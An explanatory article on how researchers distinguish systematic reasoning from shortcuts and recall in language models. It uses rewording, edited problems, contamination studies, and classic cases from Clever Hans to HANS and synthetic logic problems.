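# Telling systematic reasoning from shortcuts in AI models by rewording and changing the problem

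## What shortcuts and systematic reasoning are

A language model is a neural network (a program made of many simple connected units, whose connection strengths come from training) that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. People use such models to answer questions, write software and prove theorems. A correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. The model may have worked the problem out, or it may have relied on some feature of the question that happens to go along with the right answer. Researchers try to tell these apart by rewording the question, changing the problem so that the old answer is no longer correct, and testing the model on problems unlike those it trained on.

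Suppose Amy is taller than Bob, and Bob is taller than Cal. Is Amy taller than Cal? The answer is yes, but a model can reach that answer in several ways without comparing anyone's height.

### Clever Hans

The method is older than computers. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse named Hans that seemed to add, read and keep track of the calendar, tapping out its answers with a hoof. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans* (1907), described how he then settled the question by varying whether the questioner knew the answer and whether the horse could see the questioner.

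When Pfungst showed Hans number cards that nobody else present could see, the horse tapped the right number in 8% of 49 tests, compared with 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the card. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 sums right. When the two men repeated each sum immediately afterward, this time knowing the answer, he got 29 out of 31. Because the two kinds of trial alternated, fatigue could not explain the failures. In tests with large blinders, Hans was right in 2 of the 35 in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could.

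The cue was an unintentional movement of the questioner's head. Questioners bent forward slightly after asking, which started the tapping, and gave a tiny upward jerk when the count reached the right number, which stopped it. Pfungst reports that he could get the horse to respond as he pleased by making these movements on purpose.

At first, Pfungst's controls did not reliably remove the cues. In 39 of 108 tests with an earlier, smaller pair of blinders, nobody could tell whether Hans had peeked, and he answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Anyone who counted them as blind tests would have concluded that the horse did not need to see. In the calendar tests, Hans got 4 of 14 dates right although the questioner did not know the answers, but the horse's keeper, who did know them, was standing by. Pfungst held that if nobody present knew the answer, Hans could get it right only by thinking. That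 follows only if no other cue remains, and the keeper's presence shows how easily one can. If performance collapses when a cue is removed, that is strong evidence that the horse depended on it, but a pass rules out only that cue.

### Rules that work only on familiar items

Researchers had described many cases of machine learning models doing what the horse did, under many names, before *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped them under one name. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test items of the same kind as the training items but fails on items of a different kind. Developers usually shuffle their data, train on one part and test on the rest, so the test items are new to the model but of the same kind as the training items. The same is often true of a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers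 that developers use to compare models. A difference between the problems a model trained on and the problems it faces in a test is called distribution shift.

Their demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network learned to sort them and did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the positions no longer matched, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to sort by position. At least three rules fitted the training pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels (the moons were smaller). The network had no way to determine from the data which rule the experimenters intended, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the "intended" rule depends on who is judging. The intended rule is clearer in puzzles like the one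 about Amy, since the conclusion either follows from the premises or it doesn't.

Suppose a model trains on thousands of height puzzles, all written from the tallest person down. Half ask whether the tallest is taller than the shortest, and half ask the reverse. One rule gets every puzzle right: say yes if the first name in the puzzle is also the first name in the question, and otherwise say no. The rule also works on puzzles with new names, as long as the layout stays the same. But it can fail when the premises are swapped, as in "Bob is taller than Cal. Amy is taller than Bob. Is Amy taller than Cal?" The correct answer is still yes, but the rule gives no because the first name is now Bob. If the question were whether Cal is taller than Amy, the rule would give no again and be right by luck. Over a whole set of reordered puzzles, the rule scores 50%, the same as guessing, and a tester who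 tried only one puzzle would have an even chance of missing the fault.

A shortcut in this sense gives right answers on familiar items but fails when a cue it depends on is removed, even though the task stays the same. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) applies this to language models by counting an answer as shortcut reasoning if it passes while a hint or loophole is present and fails once the experimenter removes it. Pfungst made the same comparison, and both tests require someone to have already guessed what the cue is.

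### Recall, surface cues and rules of thumb

Critics of language models often call all shortcuts memorisation or pattern matching. These terms cover at least three different things, and a test that detects one can miss another.

Recall means that the model has seen the question before and reproduces the stored answer. Some questions require only recall. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, give the example of a benchmark item that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Someone who had never heard the name, "appeal to ignorance", could not work it out from the question. With the height puzzle, recall is a fault, and reversing the question can reveal it. A model that relies on a stored answer may still say yes when asked whether Cal is taller than Amy. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026)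 uses the same contrast between reasoning and recall. A small edit that changes the meaning should change the answer of a model that reasons, but not a recalled answer. A paraphrase should not affect reasoning but may disrupt recall, unless the model's memory of the question is loose enough to match the new wording.

Recall is hard to rule out because a model's training data may contain test questions or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. Much of that data comes from the web, where benchmarks also circulate. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish what it trained on. They searched all of the later-stage data and a 1% sample of the rest for exact copies and for reworded equivalents, meaning items from which a model could learn to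 solve a test problem even though the two share almost no phrases. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder benchmark. No single standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the pairs of test problems and equivalents, which is unsurprising because most such filters look for matching strings of text.

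Contamination can also raise a model's score on items it has not seen. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on copies of half the items in a reasoning benchmark called MuSR. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the unseen half, and reworded copies worked as well as exact ones. The model had evidently learned something about the benchmark's items in general, which a check for stored answers would not reveal. Its score on a related benchmark stayed flat, and Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that the gain was shallow. That conclusion is reasonable, but the flat score is weak evidence for it, because Olmo 3 scored 28% on the related benchmark when guessing would give about 24%, so it had little ability there for the training to improve.

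A surface cue is a feature of the wording that tends to accompany the right answer but has no bearing on it. The first-name rule relies on one. Because the rule stores no answers, it still works when the names change, so a tester who suspected only recall would change the names, see a perfect score and miss the shortcut. Nwadike and colleagues describe a milder case, a question about a man who wants to go where the people are, in which the association between "people" and the option "populated areas" is enough to pick the answer. Such cues still affect current models. The nine models in *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) often looked for a clever answer to a plain question because it had the form of a riddle.

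Other shortcuts are rules of thumb that use relevant information but hold only over a limited range. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, built a toy task with such a shortcut. The task is to decide whether a + b is at least 10, and the shortcut checks only whether a is at least 5. It gives the right answer for 7 + 6 and 2 + 3, but the wrong one for 6 + 2 and 4 + 8.

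The height puzzle also has a subtler shortcut. A model could give each person a point whenever their name comes before "is taller than", subtract a point whenever it comes after, and judge whoever has more points to be taller. Amy gets 1, Bob 0 and Cal −1, which is the correct order. This rule passes every check mentioned so far, because swapping the premises, changing the names or reversing the question doesn't affect the count. Only a longer problem exposes it. If we add "Cal is taller than Dan" and "Dan is taller than Eve", then Bob, Cal and Dan all have 0 points, and the rule doesn't determine whether Bob is taller than Dan.

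Real cases are seldom so easy to classify. *League of LLMs* (2025) describes how the model DeepSeek-R1 tried to answer a question about a Dirichlet series, a type of infinite sum from number theory. The model tried to rewrite the sum as an infinite product, a standard technique that requires the terms to have a multiplicative structure, which these lacked. Similar mistakes appeared in 22 of 280 responses. The paper classifies them as memorisation because the model seemed to mistake the question for a classic one that resembled it. That may well be how the mistake began, but the technique the model carried over was sound and failed because it didn't apply to this series.

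### Systematic reasoning

One procedure for the height puzzle has none of these limits. The solver starts from the person asked about, finds a premise that makes this person taller than someone else, moves to that someone else, and repeats until reaching the other person in the question. If several premises fit, the solver tries each. If the search succeeds, the answer is yes. If it fails, the solver searches from the other person, and if that succeeds the answer is no. If both searches fail, the premises don't determine the answer. The procedure works for any names, any order and any number of people, and for "older than" as well as "taller than". Systematic reasoning means applying the same valid procedure to every problem with the same structure, whatever its wording or content.

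The idea owes much to the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), they observed that mental abilities come in clusters, and called this systematicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the example that whoever can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted systematicity with learning a language from an enormous phrase book. A phrase-book learner might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each phrase is learned separately.

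They held that inference is systematic too. Anyone who can conclude that John went to the store from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store" can also conclude it from "John and Mary went to the store". They also give an example similar to the height puzzle: turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If the second premise is changed to "rabbits are furrier than Ferraris", nothing follows about turtles and Ferraris. So a systematic reasoner has to draw the conclusion when the structure is there and hold back when it is missing.

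Fodor and Pylyshyn directed this argument against neural networks. They explained systematicity by saying that thoughts are built from reusable parts, like sentences, and that mental processes operate on the way the parts fit together. Networks as they understood them had no such parts, so gaps in ability should turn up everywhere. The argument drew many replies. Some philosophers doubted that human thought is so systematic, pointing out how often people depart from the rules of deduction. Others, including David Chalmers and Paul Smolensky, held that a network can carry structure spread across the activity of many units. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original argument accepts that one can build a systematic network, but claims that one can just as well build an unsystematic one, because nothing about networks as such guarantees either. Anyone testing a language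 model therefore needs experiments to find out whether it is systematic about a given kind of problem.

A failed experiment has to be interpreted carefully, though. Fodor and Pylyshyn relied on the distinction between competence, what a system can do, and performance, what it does on a given occasion under given conditions. People who understand addition still make mistakes on long sums, and they do better with more time or pencil and paper. For the same reason, Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a mind might manage a short inference but fail at a longer one of the same logical type. A model that succeeds with three heights but fails with thirty could be using something like the points rule, or it could have the right procedure but lose track of the steps.

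Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search in which both the next step and the moment to stop depend on what the earlier steps found. In their notation, the system starts from a problem x and passes through states s₁, s₂ and so on, halting at the first state that satisfies a stopping condition H(x, s). In the height puzzle, the state is the person the search has reached, and the search stops when it reaches the other person in the question. With three people in a row, this takes two steps, and with thirty it takes up to twenty-nine. A single pass through the usual kinds of network has a fixed depth, so it cannot in general carry out a procedure whose length grows with the problem. A language model can keep going for as long as the problem requires by writing intermediate results in its output and reading them back.

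A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its final answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, usually by reinforcement learning. During this training, the model attempts many problems, and a program called a verifier checks each answer and determines the reward. This training has made models much better at mathematics and programming. But if the verifier checks only the final answer, the model gets the same reward for using the first-name rule as for doing the full search on every puzzle where both give the same answer.

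## Why consistency across wordings counts as evidence

The search procedure for the height puzzle uses three pieces of information: who the people are, who is taller than whom, and which two people the question is about. If a tester swaps the premises, or writes "Bob is shorter than Amy" instead of "Amy is taller than Bob", all three stay the same, and so does the answer. The first-name rule, which looks at who comes first in the text, can give a different answer as soon as the premises change places. Researchers reword questions to exploit this difference. Their argument has five steps:

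1. The answer that a valid procedure gives depends only on the structure of the problem.
2. Rewording a problem keeps its structure.
3. So a model that follows a valid procedure gives the same answer to every rewording.
4. A model that relies on a cue tends to change its answer when the rewording removes the cue.
5. So if a model keeps giving the right answer after the cue is gone, that favours the valid procedure over the cue.

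Step 3 follows from the first two, provided the model also understands each new wording. Step 2 is easy to get wrong. A tester might replace "Amy is taller than Bob" with "Bob is not taller than Amy", which also allows them to be the same height. If the tester rewrites both premises this way, Amy and Cal could be equally tall, and the correct answer is no longer yes. A model that read the new version correctly would change its answer and look inconsistent. Step 4 depends on the cue being gone, which Pfungst could not count on with his first pair of blinders. Step 5 is a judgement about evidence, so it is a matter of degree.

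### Invariance in decision theory

Rational choice theory calls this kind of consistency invariance, the principle that different descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ranked the four principles behind the standard theory of decisions under risk by how hard they are to reject. Everyone accepted invariance. Two descriptions count as the same choice if the decision maker would agree, on reflection, that they are. Theorists usually build invariance into their notation without stating it, but people often violate it, for instance by choosing differently when a treatment's results are given as death rates instead of survival rates.

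Consistency is one of the few things a decision theorist can check about preferences, because there are no correct answers to compare them with. On a reasoning test, testers can measure both whether a model's answers agree across wordings and whether they are correct.

Tversky and Kahneman describe two mechanisms that would guarantee invariance. A decision maker could translate every description into one standard form before choosing. People seem to do this when they listen to speech, since they quickly recode a sentence into a form that no longer distinguishes active from passive voice. Alternatively, a decision maker could rank gambles by their average payout, which is the same however the outcomes are grouped.

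Both mechanisms have counterparts in the height puzzle. A model could turn every version into the same list of who is taller than whom, and then search the list. The points rule is an example of the second mechanism, because it adds up points and a sum is the same in any order. Adding is a defensible rule for gambles, but it fails for heights on longer chains. So a model can use a wrong method and still be perfectly consistent across reorderings, because the method ignores order.

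### Højer's definitions

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, states the requirement mathematically. He treats a language model as a function that takes a text x and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). He writes this function, called a Markov kernel, as κ_θ(· | x), where θ stands for the model's parameters (the connection strengths it learned in training) and the dot stands for the next token.

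His first property is transformation invariance. A model has it if, for every t in T,

V(κ_θ(· | x), κ_θ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε_T.

Here T is a set of changes that preserve the logic of a text x, such as reordering its premises, and t(x) is the text after one such change, t. V is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcome or set of outcomes. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1 for one wording, and 0.7 and 0.3 for another, the distance is 0.2. The tolerance ε_T (epsilon) is the largest distance allowed. If ε_T = 0, the probabilities must be the same for both wordings.

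The second property, inferential invariance, concerns a rule of logic r, such as the rule that lets one conclude Q from "if P then Q" and P. Højer collects all the pairs (x, y) in which the conclusion y follows from the text x by that rule, and requires for each pair that

κ_θ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ_r.

The tolerance δ_r (delta) is the maximum probability the model may give to anything other than the correct conclusion. With δ_r = 0.1, the model must give the correct conclusion a probability of at least 0.9. Højer adds that this must also hold after the changes in T.

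Inferential invariance implies transformation invariance, but the reverse doesn't hold. If a model gives the same correct conclusion a probability of at least 1 − δ under two wordings, all the other outcomes share at most δ in each case. The two distributions are therefore at most δ apart, so the model is transformation-invariant with ε = δ. But a program that answers "yes" to everything has ε = 0, even though it gives the correct conclusion zero probability on puzzles whose answer is "no", which makes δ = 1.

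Taken literally, the definitions apply only to the next token. A model that began one reply with "Yes" and another with "Amy is taller" would fail the first test even though both answers are the same. The problem is worse for reasoning models, which write a lot before they answer. Testers therefore usually compare final answers. They also try only a sample of rewordings, while the definition covers every t in T.

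Højer doesn't think low values of ε and δ would show reasoning. Measuring them, he writes, "would do no more than illustrate the stability" of the kernel. Training adjusts a model to match the text it learns from, and nothing in the training objective or the network's design enforces logic. Any consistency therefore comes from regularities in the data, and he prefers to call the result "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from a sample.

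The description this argument relies on fits too many things. A short program that carries out the height search also takes in a text and returns probability 1 for the right answer and 0 for everything else. It is a Markov kernel with ε and δ both at zero, and it is still searching. A person would also fit the description if we treated her as a physical system whose present state fixes the odds of what she will say next. If being a kernel ruled out reasoning, no physical system described in this way could reason. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) had already named this kind of argument the Redescription Fallacy, which means inferring that a system lacks an ability because someone can also describe its workings in lower-level terms.

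Højer is right that neither the training objective nor the design guarantees consistency, which is a good reason to test for it. He is also right that a mapping can be stable for more than one reason, so a tester needs to know how strongly a stable result favours one explanation over another.

### How much a pass is worth

Suppose a tester writes five rewordings of a yes-or-no problem, each of which removes the cue she suspects. A model that reasons occasionally slips, getting each version right with probability 0.97. A model that relied on the cue gets each version right with probability 0.6, slightly better than guessing. The first model gets all five right with probability 0.97⁵, or about 0.86, and the second with probability 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. Five correct answers are therefore evidence of reasoning, because they are about 11 times as likely from a model that reasons as from one that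 relied on the cue.

Suppose instead that the rewordings change the phrasing but leave the cue in place, so the cue user gets each version right with probability 0.95. Its probability of five successes rises to 0.77, so five successes favour reasoning by only 1.1 to 1. A tester who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should put reasoning at 92% in the earlier case and 53% in this one. The model's score is the same in both cases, so a report of "no drop under paraphrasing" means little unless the reader knows what the paraphrases removed.

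Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, for a given method, success on one rewording doesn't change the probability of success on the next. This assumption is often false. If one program produced all five versions and left the same second cue in each, a model that relies on cues might get all five right or all five wrong. In the extreme case, five rewordings provide no more evidence than one, and the ratio is 0.97/0.6, or about 1.6 to 1. Testers can reduce this dependence by making different kinds of changes and using many different problems.

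The ratio also compares reasoning with only one alternative. The points rule gets every reordered three-person puzzle right, so five correct answers on those puzzles very slightly favour it over a reasoner that sometimes makes mistakes. More correct answers on reordered puzzles, however many, would not be evidence for reasoning over the points rule.

A single failure can outweigh several successes, depending on how often we expect a reasoner to make mistakes. If the model gets four of the five rewordings right, the odds shift to about 2 to 1 in favour of the cue user, because a reasoner who is right 97% of the time rarely slips. If we had assumed that reasoners are right 90% of the time, the same result would still favour reasoning, by about 1.3 to 1.

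### What a pass leaves open

A program that always answers "yes" is consistent across wordings without doing any reasoning, so consistency alone is not evidence of reasoning. Requiring correct answers as well rules out that program, but not a system that has stored every answer.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side's replies all make sense. The list is finite because people type at a finite speed with a finite set of characters. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine would reply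 sensibly to anything, however the judge worded it, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of all the replies.

Block was attacking the idea that intelligence just is the capacity to respond sensibly, so he needed only a machine that was logically possible. He accepted a rough estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations for his list, more than the number of particles in the universe. But a tester wants to know how an actual network works, so the size of the list matters. Suppose height puzzles draw on 100 names and use one fixed phrasing. With three people, there are 970,200 ways to choose and rank the names, two orders for the premises and six possible questions, which makes about 11.6 million puzzles. A computer could easily store the answers to those, but no computer could store answers to the roughly 2 × 10²⁷ puzzles with ten people. A model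 that does well on ten-person puzzles drawn at random therefore isn't looking them up one by one.

A model could still be using something smaller than a full lookup table. Block suggests a hybrid machine that stores a fairly small number of conversations and uses a set of tricks for the rest. It would need to do only as well as an ordinary, distractible person. This is much closer to the real worry about language models, which may recall familiar questions and use shortcuts on others. Millière and Buckner propose treating pure lookup as the null hypothesis, the default that researchers try to refute with evidence. They think language models do more than look things up, because models can blend patterns from their training data into new text.

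McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that even the full table is as unintelligent as it seems. Nobody would have to think of the replies in advance, because an engineer could start with a program that models a human mind and automatically transform it, replacing calculation with storage. The table would then be an optimised version of the original program, and McDermott argues that we should credit it with whatever mental states we credited to the original.

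That may be right about intelligence, but systematic reasoning is a narrower matter. Suppose an engineer runs the height search on every puzzle with up to five people and stores the results in a table. A valid procedure produced the answers, but the table has no entry for six people, while the search handles six exactly as it handles five. However it was filled, the table doesn't apply the procedure to every problem with the same structure. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, similarly say that a giant table of sums would not be competent at addition because it couldn't deal with new cases. McDermott also points out that Block's argument works only if someone fixes the length of the conversation beforehand. A tester who goes beyond the limits a table's makers planned for can expose it through behaviour alone.

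Block considers the objection that his machine can pass only tests of a limited length. He replies that people have limits too, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years. He grants that without boredom, memory limits and death, people could probably go on indefinitely, whereas his machine would still reach the end of its list. But he adds that this claim requires separating the mechanism that produces the replies from the things that interfere with it. Anyone interpreting a model's failures has to make the same separation.

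### What a failure leaves open

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance in the 1960s. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) illustrates it with English speakers who accidentally say "I swimmed yesterday" or lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses. They know the grammar but make these mistakes because of limits on attention or working memory. Similarly, infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support, so the dropping probably reflects poor motor control.

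The word "competence" can sound too much like human knowledge to apply to a machine, so Millière and Rathkopf define it as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard for a task under ideal conditions. They define performance as how closely the system's behaviour meets that standard in an experiment. They complain that researchers readily doubt that a language model's success shows competence, but seldom doubt that its failure shows a lack of competence.

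They describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide a model's competence. One is an extra demand that the test makes. To find out whether a model is sensitive to grammar, a researcher can ask it which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" is the better sentence, or compare the probabilities it gives to the two. Hu and Frank found that comparing probabilities often gives better results, because answering the question also requires the ability to make explicit judgements about sentences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a model can't respond in the format of a test about other people's mistaken beliefs but may still give the right ending a higher probability than the wrong one.

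Another obstacle is too little computation. A model that has to answer immediately may fail a problem it solves when it can write out its steps. This matters for rewording because a longer or more roundabout version of a problem can take more steps to solve. The last obstacle is interference inside the network, for example when leftover memorised answers disrupt a general method the network has also learned.

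These explanations could excuse any failure, so a tester needs a way to check them. Firestone's example is Nim, a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, but that might be only because their vocal tracts can't make the sounds. Researchers removed this obstacle by raising Nim among people and teaching him sign language. He picked up some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the competence. Similarly, if a model fails a reworded height puzzle, a tester can let it write for longer, or use shorter sentences while keeping the new order of the premises. If it then succeeds, the original failure was probably one of performance. If it still fails every reordered puzzle, however short the puzzle and however much it writes, those limits no longer explain the failures.

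Removing an obstacle can also give the model part of the solution. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) gave models an outline of the steps that had led to success on similar problems. For dilemmas, the steps were to identify the competing positions, think of ways to resolve the conflict, and work out where each would lead. The strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points on ill-structured problems and 18.8 on dilemmas, while weaker models lost accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that capable models have abilities they don't use unprompted. The weaker models' losses support this, since an outline that supplied most of the solution should have helped them too. But choosing a plan is part of solving an open-ended problem, and the outline gave the models that plan.

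### Would a pure reasoner show no drop?

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) take the strictest position, that a model relying purely on reasoning would show no drop in accuracy when the wording changed. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional subjects, in two ways. One version was a paraphrase, and the other referred to key people and things indirectly, through a related property or event. Across six models, average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

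An ideal reasoner that never slips and understands every wording would score the same on every version, but a real one seldom would. A model that is right 97% of the time on any wording would miss an average of three questions in 100 on each version. If its slips were independent, its scores on two versions would match exactly only about one time in six, and a gap of two or three points would be unremarkable. The indirect versions also require the model to work out who or what the question is about, so a model that reasoned well but didn't recognise the description would lose marks for missing knowledge.

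A small drop in accuracy doesn't show that a model is reasoning, either. DeepSeek-R1 lost only 3.2 points on the indirect versions and gained 4.1 on the paraphrases, but it scored 29% on the originals, where guessing among four options would score 25%. Qwen3-235B lost 13.5 points on the paraphrases but still got 70% of them right, more than twice as many as DeepSeek-R1. Ranking the models by their drop would put DeepSeek-R1 ahead, even though it scored close to chance on the originals.

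DeepSeek-R1's score is suspicious. In another of Reddy M and Karmakar's experiments, models had to fill in a word missing from a question. The other five models each gave the exact word at least half the time, but DeepSeek-R1 never did. Reddy M and Karmakar take this as a sign of an unusual, spread-out form of memorisation. A simpler possibility is that the test cut off or misread DeepSeek-R1's output, because the model writes at length before answering. If so, we could infer little about its competence from its low scores.

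GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 8.9 points on the paraphrases, which it had written itself. Its own phrasing may have been easier for it to process. Rewording can make questions easier as well as harder, so an average change in accuracy near zero can hide many answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

### Pairing paraphrases with edited numbers

A tester can learn more by combining a change that should not affect the answer with one that should. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* tested three reasoning models on 250 school mathematics problems in eleven languages and found that they could sometimes answer correctly with no chain of thought. The study used both kinds of change to determine whether the models had worked out the answer inside the network, which it calls latent reasoning, or remembered it.

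For each model and language, the researchers made two new versions of each problem that the model had solved in this way. In one, Gemini-2.5-Flash paraphrased and reordered the text but kept every number. In the other, the researchers changed only one number, usually by 1 or 2.

The table shows the results for the largest model in English.

| | No chain of thought | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
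| Paraphrase: correct answer | 81% | 99% |
| Edited number: old answer | 32% | 20% |

The researchers conclude that the models remember some answers but mostly recalculate. The results on the edited problems are strong evidence against simple recall as the main explanation, since a model that only repeated stored answers would have given the old answer nearly every time. The true rate of recall is probably lower than 32%, because around 10% of the edited problems still had the same answer. In Japanese, though, the figure without a chain of thought was 47%, so recall may play a larger part in some languages.

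The evidence that the models calculate correctly is weaker. The study scored the edited problems only by whether the model repeated the old answer, so a wrong new answer counted in the model's favour. The standard for the paraphrased problems was also lenient, because a problem counted as solved if any of ten attempts was right. A model with a 15% chance of success on each attempt would solve about 80% of problems by that standard. However, the paraphrasing may not explain all of the shortfall from 100%. The researchers had picked problems that the model got right at least once in ten attempts, and some of those successes were probably lucky and would not have recurred even with the original wording.

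A model can score perfectly on both paraphrased problems and problems with changed numbers while using a shortcut that works only for problems with the same structure. Take the problem "A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 5. How many are left?" A model might have learned that problems about selling things usually require multiplying two of the numbers and subtracting the third. The paraphrase keeps 4, 6 and 5, so the rule still gives the correct answer, 19. If the edit changes 4 trays to 5, the rule gives 25, which is also correct. The rule would fail if the baker sold 5 trays' worth of rolls out of 8, or gave some away before filling the trays, but paraphrasing the problem or changing a number doesn't test those cases.

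## Models trained on data whose rule is known

A model is more likely to learn a shortcut like the one for the baker problem if the shortcut solves most of the problems in its training data. Outsiders can't check whether it does for most large models, because the developers don't publish the data. Some researchers therefore train models themselves, on data they have built or examined closely. They know which rule determines the right answers, and they can work out which other rules would also fit the training data. They test the model on problems where the true rule and a shortcut give different answers.

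On height puzzles with the premises swapped, a model that follows the first-name rule scores no better than one that guesses. We can still tell the two apart by predicting every answer the rule gives, including the wrong ones, and checking whether the model gives the same answers.

### Word overlap instead of meaning

Researchers used this approach on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models predicted an implication whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. Models could learn this shortcut from MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs, because it was usually right there. MNLI had 2,158 pairs with this overlap in which the first sentence implied the second, and only 261 in which it did not. In 133 of those 261, the first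 sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, so a model could handle them by learning one exception.

McCoy and his co-authors built a test set of 30,000 pairs, called HANS, around three cues:

- The second sentence uses only words from the first, as in "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".
- The second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first, as in "The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced".
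- The second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first, as in "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" and "The actor slept".

The cue gives the wrong verdict in all these examples. In HANS, it gives the wrong verdict for half the pairs and the right one for the other half.

They trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, one of the best language models of the time, which scored 84% on ordinary MNLI test questions. On HANS, all four were almost always right when the cue gave the right answer. When the cue gave the wrong answer, they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. A model that always answered yes would produce the same pattern, but it could not have done so well on MNLI. Something about the HANS sentences must have prompted the yes answers, and word overlap is the most likely cause. BERT did not always follow the cue. It scored 39% on pairs like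 "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% when the second sentence only swapped the subject and object of the first.

The sentences were also harder than usual for people. Online workers got 76% right, and three linguists got 97%. But the workers did about equally well whether the correct answer was yes or no, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the models' lopsided errors.

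When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, about 8% of its original size, most of the models did very well on HANS. This suggests that the original training data caused much of their earlier failure. The additions also made HANS a weaker test, because the models had now seen its sentence types. In a further experiment, the researchers left some types out of the additions. BERT handled several of these, but scored 0% on pairs in which a passive first sentence did imply the second. The additions still included many pairs in which a passive first sentence did not imply the second, so BERT had probably learned another shortcut, answering "no" whenever the first sentence was passive.

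### The same logic problems drawn in two ways

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) generated all the problems in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* themselves. Each problem lists facts and if-then rules about a person called Alice, and the task is to decide whether another statement about her follows. For example, a problem might state that Alice is kind, that if she is kind she is brave, and that if she is brave and tall she is happy. The correct answer to "Is Alice happy?" is no, because nothing establishes that she is tall. The problems use 5 to 30 adjectives and up to 120 rules, and need at most six steps of reasoning.

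A simple procedure called forward chaining solves all of these problems. The solver starts with the facts, adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions hold, and repeats until nothing new appears. Zhang and his co-authors proved that BERT could carry out this procedure by constructing a version with weights they chose by hand. The first layer reads the problem, and each later layer performs a round of chaining. The 12-layer network solved every problem that needed up to ten steps. So if a trained BERT fails on these problems, too little computation can't be the reason.

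Two methods generated the training problems. One picks facts and rules at random and then computes the answer. The other first assigns which adjectives are true of Alice and then picks facts and rules consistent with those choices. Either method can produce any problem in the class. The table shows BERT's accuracy, in percent, by the number of reasoning steps.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
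|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Training on a mixture of the two gave high accuracy on both. But when the researchers slightly changed the answers-first method so that problems had more alternative proofs, accuracy at six steps fell to 55.2%.

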